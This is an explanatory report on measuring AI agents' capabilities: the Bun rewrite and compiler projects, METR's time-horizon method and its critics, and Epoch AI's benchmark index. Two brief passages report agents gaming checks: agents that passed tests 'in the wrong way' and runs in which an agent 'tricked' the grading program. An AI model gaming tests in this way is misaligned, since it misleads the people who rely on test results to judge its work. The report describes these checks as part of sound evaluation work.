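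Sumner merged the new version once it had passed Bun's whole test suite, over a million checks, on every platform. It still introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had stopped working. The team later fixed them all. In one case, the agents had kept an important step inside a debugging check. Zig runs the code inside such a check in every version, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the feature worked in development but failed in some users' projects.

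Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers about a year. That may be low, because such projects often overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years as developers keep adding features to the old version. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account isn't neutral. But the result did go into real use, as Willison found signs of the new Bun in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

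Both jobs came with unusually good ways to check the work. Compilers have large public test suites, and GCC provides correct results to compare against. Bun had its own tests and the old program as a reference. Most new software has neither, so these successes don't show that agents could have built an equally large program from a vague description.

### How much was the model and how much the scaffold?

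The clearest way to measure a scaffold's effect is to run the same model in several scaffolds. The effect was fairly modest for o3 on METR's tasks, but GPT-5.4 reproduced the results of nearly twice as many scientific papers in one scaffold as in another. So when each company tests its model in its own scaffold, the models' ranking partly reflects the scaffolds.

Scaffold changes also affect comparisons over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page warns that Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a jump in its scores around then may not come from better models. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the official SWE-bench leaderboard ran the current models in one common scaffold that month. METR's maintainer study also used a single scaffold, so the improvement it found between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 came from the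 models.

The compiler project depended on both the model and the setup. When the agents first tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini changed the setup so that GCC compiled most of the files and the new compiler handled only a random selection. This gave each agent different bugs to work on, and the same model then finished the job. But earlier models had failed at the project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Carlini doesn't report giving the older models the final setup, so we can't tell exactly how much of the success came from the newer model and how much from the setup.

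### What had become routine by early 2026?

By early 2026, developers could routinely give an agent a small, clearly described bug to fix in a project with good tests, though they still had to read the result. Code from 2025 models often needed another round of changes to satisfy a maintainer, but increasingly for reasons of style. The newsletter Latent Space (2026) describes a sharp rise in scores on one tier of FrontierCode's tasks going into December 2025, and suggests that this is when people could start giving agents goals instead of individual edits.

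Mechanical translation of code was also becoming practical. Willison highlights Lattner's point that rewriting and translating code were becoming work for AI. The Bun project supports this, but it came in May and involved a newer model and an engineer who knew the program thoroughly.

Agents needed much closer supervision when a change depended on a project's unwritten rules, or when a large program kept growing. In October 2026, Cognition reported that models still struggled to infer what users wanted and to foresee the long-term effects of their changes. On the longest jobs, supervisors had to build the tests, notice when agents had passed them in the wrong way, and decide whether the result was safe to release. This took less time than writing the code, but supervisors had to be capable of judging the code without the tests.

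## How long a task can an AI agent complete, and how fast is that growing?

With good tests and a capable supervisor, agents could finish jobs as large as the C compiler and the Bun translation, but two hand-picked projects aren't enough to measure a growth rate. Measuring one requires having both old and new models attempt many tasks of different lengths. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind.

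### How METR measures a time horizon

The original task set, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 took between one minute and about 30 hours, and covered software, machine learning, security and general reasoning. The last seven were machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. METR turns such a set into a time horizon in five steps:

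1. It times people on the tasks. For all but the shortest tasks, these are hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who get the same instructions and tools as the agents.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If there are no usable times, METR relies on an estimate.
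3. It runs an agent on every task several times, about eight in the original study and six more recently. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the program.
4. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which simplifies to:

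*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *h* and β are two numbers that METR fits for each model. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 1/2 for any β, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h*/4^(1/β).

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original study found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. That is a ratio of four, so β is close to 1 and the formula becomes *h*/(*h* + *t*):

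| Human time | Predicted success of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

To estimate the growth rate, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

These estimates are useful only if the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for models. It was a good guide on METR's original tasks, where the correlation between models' average success on a task and the logarithm of its human time had a magnitude of 0.91. That is stronger than the typical correlation between one model's results and another's (0.73).

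### What a time horizon doesn't mean

METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours. A set of 1,000 one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people, or many copies of a model, could divide the problems among themselves.

The human testers in the comparison are also new to the project, and METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. When METR tried a few real jobs from its own code, hired testers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that METR counts as two hours might therefore take an insider 7 to 24 minutes.

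Not every task shorter than the horizon should be handed to a model, either. METR (2026), a reply to critics by one of the original study's main authors, points out that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work a model takes over, because the remaining failures tend to be complicated and take a person longer to sort out.

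GPT-5's repeated runs showed that a 50% horizon doesn't mean a model has an even chance of success on each attempt at a task, and the same is true of other models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that, for 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result. METR's curves would predict about 60% if repeated runs were independent.

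### From one hour to more than sixteen

METR has changed its tasks and its calculations along the way, so its results make most sense in order.

| Published | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Doubling every 212 days; Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes |
| January 2026 | 228 | Doubling every 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023, 89 since 2024; Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes |
| March 2026 | 228, with a corrected curve | Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours |
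| May 2026 | 228 | Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more |
| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | Doubling about every 3.6 months |

The March 2025 study covered 13 models, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time was 171 to 249 days, or about six to eight months. The estimate from 2024 models alone was around three months, but METR thought there were too few of those models to trust it.

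The study also looked at why the horizon had grown. Its reviewers sorted 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1 according to the type of failure. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in two. But o1 gave up or submitted unchecked work in 16, compared with eight for GPT-4. The counts aren't directly comparable because o1's failures came on harder tasks, but getting better at abandoning a failed approach would help most on long tasks.

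Adding the 2025 models reduced the doubling time on the old tasks to 196 days. In January 2026, METR retested 14 models on a revised task set, Time Horizon 1.1, which dropped 15 tasks, added 73 and reworked 53. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024.

The same models got different estimates on the new tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for the older models and a higher one for the newer model make the measured growth faster. METR considers the new task set an improvement, and it probably is, but changing the tasks shortened the estimated recent doubling time by a fifth.

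### How much can two models tell us?

In the January figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon doubled log₂(320/60) = 2.4 times in 273 days, or about once every 113 days.

METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The lower figure implies 1.5 doublings, one every 182 days, and the upper figure implies 3.6, one every 76 days. Uncertainty about this one model therefore allows a doubling time anywhere from two and a half to six months.

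Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon also has an uncertainty interval, from 32 to 106 minutes. If both models' horizons vary independently, the estimated doubling time ranges from 61 to 401 days. That range is too wide to be useful, but it overstates the uncertainty because the two models share part of their error. This shared error is also why METR trusts the slope of its trend more than any single horizon. Comparing the two models suggests a faster pace than the old seven-month doubling time, but doesn't show whether 89 or 131 days is more accurate.

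### Twelve hours, or perhaps five

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its calculation. Its fitting program penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had lengthened recent 50% horizons. Fixing it lowered them by up to 20%. The January figures in the example above come from before the correction. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the example's doubling time would be 130 days instead of 113.

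With the corrected curve, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. The problem is that METR's longest task takes about 30 hours. When a model passes most of the tasks, there are too few failures to show clearly where its curve falls, so the estimate depends more on the curve's assumed shape.

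In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) worked out how far the estimate for Opus 4.6 would move under other reasonable assumptions:

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| As if it had passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

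In the second row, a better record lowers the score because of how the curve is fitted. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower everywhere. Without them, the curve would be steeper, the 50% horizon would be shorter, and the 80% horizon would nearly double to over two hours. The model's published 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, while the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter. Some of that widening gap comes from the formula rather than from the model becoming less dependable.

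We can't say which of these figures is right, but all of them lie within METR's published interval and imply faster growth than the old trend of doubling every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to about three hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, 346 days later. The lowest figure in the table is well above that and implies a doubling time of about 143 days. The standard figure implies 97 days.

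In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more. METR's tasks could not reliably measure beyond 16 hours, so from then on the chart could show that a new model had passed that limit, but not by how much.

### Did METR time the right people?

Nathan Witkin makes the harshest published criticism in *Against the METR graph*, concluding that the graph "cannot be saved". Much of his case concerns METR's measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and got roughly three successful attempts per task. It paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task got a speed bonus. When METR reviewed recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, it found that people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of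 the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

METR largely accepts that its times are too long for an expert who knows the project. But other choices make the times shorter. METR ignores failed attempts, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. It also combines the successful times using the geometric mean, and an ordinary average would raise them by about 25%. A model's horizon therefore depends on which human it is compared with, and a headline such as "AI can now do five-hour tasks" leaves that out.

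The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times. If every human time is five times too long, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon drops from 60 minutes to 12 and Opus 4.5's from 320 to 64, which is still 2.4 doublings in 273 days. Witkin anticipated this argument and argues that the error probably grows with task length, since specialists may save little time on a two-minute job and a great deal on a long one.

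If METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour but its five-hour tasks take half as long as it estimates, Opus 4.5's horizon would drop to 160 minutes. The doubling time in the example would then rise from 113 days to 193, nearly back to the long-run pace.

Over the whole chart, the same kind of error has far less effect, because METR's task lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the estimated lengths were five times too high for the longest tasks and exactly right for the shortest, about 11 doublings would remain, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 8.5. Witkin's objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but it is a stronger objection to the claim that this growth recently sped up. In its reply, METR concedes that errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025,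 a point it credits to Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the reply's author.

### Too few long tasks, and most of them untimed

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has human times for only five of them and uses estimates for the rest. When METR compared earlier estimates with times it measured later, 80% were within a factor of four. Times from single human attempts weren't much more precise, with 80% within a factor of three of the task's true length.

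Random errors of this size bias the results at the top of the range, because the tasks that appear longest include more than their share of overestimates. A task that METR estimates at 20 hours, for example, may take only 10. A model that passes these tasks therefore looks better than it is. METR thinks this effect could justify cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though it can't rule out anything from no cut to 60%. The same adjustment made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so noisy task lengths tend to exaggerate recent growth in particular.

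Witkin also objected that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. In November 2026 the independent analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated everything with that uncertainty included, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The intervals for individual models widened by 14%, much less than Witkin had expected. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

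This is good evidence that noise in the human times doesn't create the trend. It doesn't fully settle Witkin's point about errors that grow with task length. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which the public data can't test. Those tasks would then look shorter than they would for the average tester, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. Witkin expects the opposite bias, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

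### How much depends on the choice of tasks?

METR regards the selection of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. A few tasks can change a model's result substantially. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. But it shortens Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 failed one of these problems in every run and passed two others in a quarter of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed all three nearly every time.

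The increase from Opus 4.5's January figure to Opus 4.6's implies a doubling time of about two months if the public tasks are included, and nearly six months if they are not. Both sets of tasks are defensible, so in February 2026 the same model could have been used to argue for or against an acceleration.

Models may have seen the answers to public tasks in training. Witkin estimated that a third of the medium and long tasks in the original study came from groups with published solutions. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the research problems. METR thinks the improvement is real, since the model does unusually well on this type of problem in general. The small effect on other models also suggests that leaked answers aren't driving the trend.

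Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for models rises with the time humans need to complete it, instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the curve was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was only slightly harder for models than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve might have other flat or steep stretches at longer task lengths.

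The speed-up of 2024, when leading models crossed the flat stretch, still appears when Nguyen and Fithian estimate each model's ability directly and rescale it. Their results are almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR fits a straight line through the flat stretch, so its figures follow overall ability more closely than a literal reading of "time horizon" would. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale. That is true, and it limits what we can conclude about "intelligence" from the chart, but models are still finishing tasks that take people longer and longer.

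### Tidy tasks and other kinds of work

Every task on METR's original chart has a clear goal and a program that can check the result. None involves working with other people or agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it. To see how much this matters, METR scored the tasks that take a minute or more on 16 kinds of messiness, such as an unfamiliar situation or a limited resource. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

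Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points beyond what the task's length predicted. No model in the 2025 study completed more than 30% of the tasks in the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the main finding. METR replies that the trend was similar in both halves. On tasks shorter than an hour, messy or not, the success rate rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023.

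Both are right about the data they cite. Messiness clearly lowers the level of performance. METR's result on the trend comes from comparing fairly tidy tasks with very tidy ones, so it is weak evidence about work as messy as a research paper.

METR has also measured horizons outside its main task set and found exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. Horizons in maths were similar to those in software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because models misread what they saw. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would manage only one to three minutes of such work. At one doubling every seven months, that gap equals three to four years of progress. These measurements date from 2025, and GPT-5.4's score on desktop tasks in March 2026 suggests that the gap has since narrowed.

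The method doesn't work for some kinds of tasks. When METR tried it on questions about videos, the time humans needed barely predicted which ones models would get right, and a time horizon means little without that relationship. OpenAI found something similar with paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should reflect the hours it takes, but it had no relation to models' success, and METR doesn't know why.

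A check on SWE-bench Verified gave an even shorter doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the benchmark underestimates how long the easiest bugs take to fix, which would understate the weaker models' horizons and make growth look too fast. Much of the other evidence for a speed-up is similarly narrow, since Epoch AI found it mostly in programming and maths. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), horizons on work inside AI companies are far shorter than the chart suggests.

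### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

After May 2026, METR had to assess new models without a reliable estimate of their time horizons. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR judged the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, but it couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability, so the results don't rule out faster progress. Mythos 5 still sometimes misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information.

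By September METR was relying on a few demanding tests. METR (2026) used five of them to assess Claude Opus 5.5. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and in another the model rated conceptual arguments. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its result in the training competition and information from Anthropic, the model's developer. This is much less evidence than 228 tasks provide.

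The update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026 extended the chart again, adding more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. It put the doubling time at about 110 days (3.6 months), between January's figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so the fast trend had continued on harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates, so the earlier concern about untimed long tasks applies to them too.

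Horizons would reach a working month, 167 hours, about a year sooner if they doubled every 3.6 months instead of every seven. The March 2025 study predicted that they would reach it between late 2028 and early 2031. Getting there from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 takes 3.8 more doublings, which would finish in spring 2028 at the slower rate and spring 2027 at the faster one. In its reply to critics, METR gives a good reason not to take either date literally. Most human projects that last months depend on other people, and none of METR's tasks at the time involved going back and forth with a person. A "one-month horizon" would cover only solitary, well-specified work, which few people ever do for a whole month.

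In the update, METR also tested models' judgement on tasks it chose for their relevance to automating AI research. In one task, models had to design a new test of AI ability, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, writes that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

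According to the same account, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR's bar is lower than actual usefulness. Either way the models improved, but a doubling time can't be calculated from verbal ratings. An expert also has to assess each result, whereas a program can grade thousands of coding runs. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

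## Do combined benchmark scores show that progress sped up?

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from models' benchmark scores. Unlike METR's time horizon, the ECI doesn't depend on how long tasks take people, so it is a partly separate check on whether progress sped up in 2024.

### How to put different tests on one scale

A saturated benchmark can't separate good models from excellent ones. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark can also be too hard to separate weak models, because a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. Designers can widen a benchmark's range by mixing easy and hard questions, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that this leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

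The index joins many benchmarks of different difficulty instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. They assume that these determine the model's score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. METR uses the same kind of curve, but Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty from the scores themselves rather than from human working time.

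For example, take two invented tests, both with a slope of 0.2:

| Model's ability | Easy test (difficulty 130) | Hard test (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 130 | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| 140 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 150 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88.1% |

Ability rises by 10 points from row to row, but above 140 the easy test alone would make progress look as if it were slowing, and the hard test alone would make it look as if it were suddenly speeding up.

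Epoch AI has to work in the other direction, from scores to abilities. Suppose model A took only the easy test and got 50%, model C took only the hard test and got 50%, and model B got 88.1% on the easy test and 11.9% on the hard one. A score of 88.1% means odds of about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. Dividing 2 by the slope of 0.2 puts B 10 points above the easy test's difficulty, and the same calculation for B's other score puts it 10 points below the hard test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 20 points harder, and C is 20 points more able than A, although they never took the same test.

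Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so the method estimates everything at once by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, because the predicted scores would stay the same if we added 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

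Giving each model a single number is a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. But the overall trend didn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks, since the typical yearly rate barely changed when the researchers recalculated it 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time.

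They also looked for signs that companies were training models specifically to score well on benchmarks. Models' estimated ability was slightly higher on benchmarks that leading companies report in their announcements than on benchmarks they don't. The gap equaled about a fifth of a year's progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produce gaps at least that large.

### The bend in 2024

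To look for a speed-up, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and kept only the 17 models that had set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. In the best fit, the bend fell on 8 April 2024, and the top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

The 90% intervals are fairly wide, putting the later pace at 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one and the bend between March 2023 and August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled its data 2,000 times, the bent line did better than a single straight line in 80% or 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the bent line for its extra flexibility. The same method gave a 40% speed-up in the growth of METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

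Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on artificial data in which progress never sped up, and on average it still reported a speed-up in 38% of cases, so this kind of result calls for caution. On the real data, the search found that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.95, also in April 2024, just short of the factor of 2 they required for a detection. They recommend using the method as an alarm that should prompt further investigation, which seems right.

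A later Epoch AI analysis, with data from September 2026, separates reasoning models from other models. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The two trend lines don't have to meet, and when the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

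That jump may help explain why the first analysis put the bend five months before any reasoning model existed. Two connected lines can't include a jump, so they can only approximate one by having the steeper line start early.

But the underlying scores suggest that something else also changed in early 2024. The figure of 6 points a year is an average of two very different years:

| Period | Record among non-reasoning models | Gain |
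|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) to Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | 0.3 |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) to GPT-4.5 (137.6) | 11.1 |

For almost a year, no company improved much on GPT-4. Then models that didn't reason at length gained 11 points in a year, not far below the pace of the reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the flat year may be partly measurement error. Even so, the comparison of 14 points with 6 probably exaggerates how much of the speed-up came from reasoning models.

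### Eight curves, tested on later data

A line with a bend nearly always fits past data better than a line without one, because it has more freedom to follow the data. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted models that it hadn't yet seen. The study used four measures:

| Measure | What it combines | Sped up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Scores on dozens of benchmarks | Yes |
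| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Maths index | Answers to individual questions from several maths benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Attempts at unusual machine-learning problems | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In order of how fast they imply progress will grow, they were:

1. One straight line.
2. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.
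3. A straight line that may bend once, if the data justify it.
4. A line that steepens slowly, with the logarithm of time.
5. A quadratic curve.
6. A power curve, whose exponent the data determine.
7. An exponential curve.
8. A hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

On METR's logarithmic scale, an exponential curve means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with later data. It then added one more data point, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit. This procedure penalizes curves that overreact to recent data. For example, a quadratic fitted to a few months of unusually fast progress will predict extremely fast progress over the next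 few months, and it will have large errors if progress turns out to be ordinary.

Epoch AI also wanted to rule out the possibility that more frequent releases were creating the appearance of faster progress. It ran the analysis on four versions of each dataset:

- only the models that set a record
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
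- the best score on each day, with the steps between records smoothed out

The main conclusions were the same every time.

Across the three measures that sped up, the two separate lines predicted best, but several of the upward-curving alternatives also did well on each measure, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate. Progress may have moved once to a faster, constant pace, or it may have been accelerating ever since. These possibilities look similar over two years of data but lead to very different forecasts.

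The three results are also less independent than they look. The maths index and the ECI share several benchmarks, including FrontierMath. METR's tasks weren't among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, so agreement between METR's results and the ECI is stronger evidence than agreement between the ECI and the maths index.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions, but this is weak evidence that progress stayed steady. Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real speed-up. WeirdML also gives models only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on work under such tight limits, so the training may not have sped up progress there.

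Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up at all outside programming and mathematics. The measures that show faster progress mostly cover these two areas, where answers are easy to check and companies have deliberately pushed for improvement. The ECI covers a wider range of work than the other measures, but Ho and colleagues think its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning too.

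The study is good evidence that progress sped up in technical work whose results can be checked. It can't show whether models also began to improve faster at things like negotiating or giving advice. Nobody has filled this gap yet, because few benchmarks can usefully score both a model from 2023 and one from 2026.

### Did the pace rise during 2025?

Comparing ECI scores for models from the start and end of the year can test this, as long as both scores come from the same version of the index. Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds data, so old scores change.

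| Version of the index | o1, December 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | 142.3 | 154.0 | 12.7 |
| Data to September 2026 | 142.7 | 153.1 | 11.3 |

Refitting lowered the apparent pace of progress in 2025 by about a tenth, although neither model had changed. The rates before and after refitting are both below the trends in the matching versions of Epoch AI's analysis, which were 15.5 points a year in the earlier version and 14 in the later one.

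The shortfall probably doesn't reflect a real slowdown. In the later version, o1 was 1.6 points above the trend line when it came out and Gemini 3 Pro was about a point below it, which makes the rise between them look smaller. Starting from o1-mini in September 2024 instead gives 13.9 points a year. Given the two models' 90% intervals, the rate could be anywhere from 8 to 15 points a year, so the comparison is consistent with the trend but doesn't support the idea that 2025 was faster.

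Splitting the year in two doesn't show a speed-up either. The table below uses the later version of the index to compare the pace from o1 to a model released partway through 2025 with the pace from that model to either Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 Pro at the end of the year.

| Dividing model | Pace before it | Pace after it, to Gemini 3 Pro | Pace after it, to GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April) | 13.4 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
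| o3-pro (June) | 10.1 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 (August) | 11.5 | 10.8 | 14.7 |

Three of the six comparisons show progress speeding up during the year and three show it slowing down, so the answer depends on which models are compared. The gains are too small relative to the margins of error for the ECI to detect a change of pace within 2025, though a large change would probably have shown up.

### The argument over GPT-5

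When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people found it underwhelming, and the public argument was about whether progress had stalled. Some took the release as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would not arrive soon. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* complains that one such sceptic, Sriram Krishnan, had so far offered only "GPT-5" as a reason. It also disagrees with Jack Clark of Anthropic, who still thought it would be possible to build extremely powerful AI by the end of 2026.

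OpenAI had already released much of the improvement since GPT-4 under other names when it released GPT-5, whose name invited comparison with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that o1 and o3 shocked people, while the other releases since GPT-4 were more incremental. The ECI scores fit this account. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, but only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which had come out two months earlier.

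GPT-5 was almost exactly on the later trend line, although many people took its release as a sign that progress had plateaued. The line gives 150.1 points for the release day, and GPT-5's score is 150.0. Epoch AI defines that score as 150, but the definition doesn't force the trend line to pass through it.

Ryan Greenblatt was pessimistic in a more careful way in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year, he had thought that a big expansion of reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, by about 50% on METR's measure, but without any very large jumps.

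Greenblatt also thought the data might reflect a single step up with o3 in April, followed by a return closer to the old pace. The ECI gives this some support, since the pace was lower after o3 than before it in both comparisons above. But the differences are small, and dividing the year at o3-pro instead reverses them.

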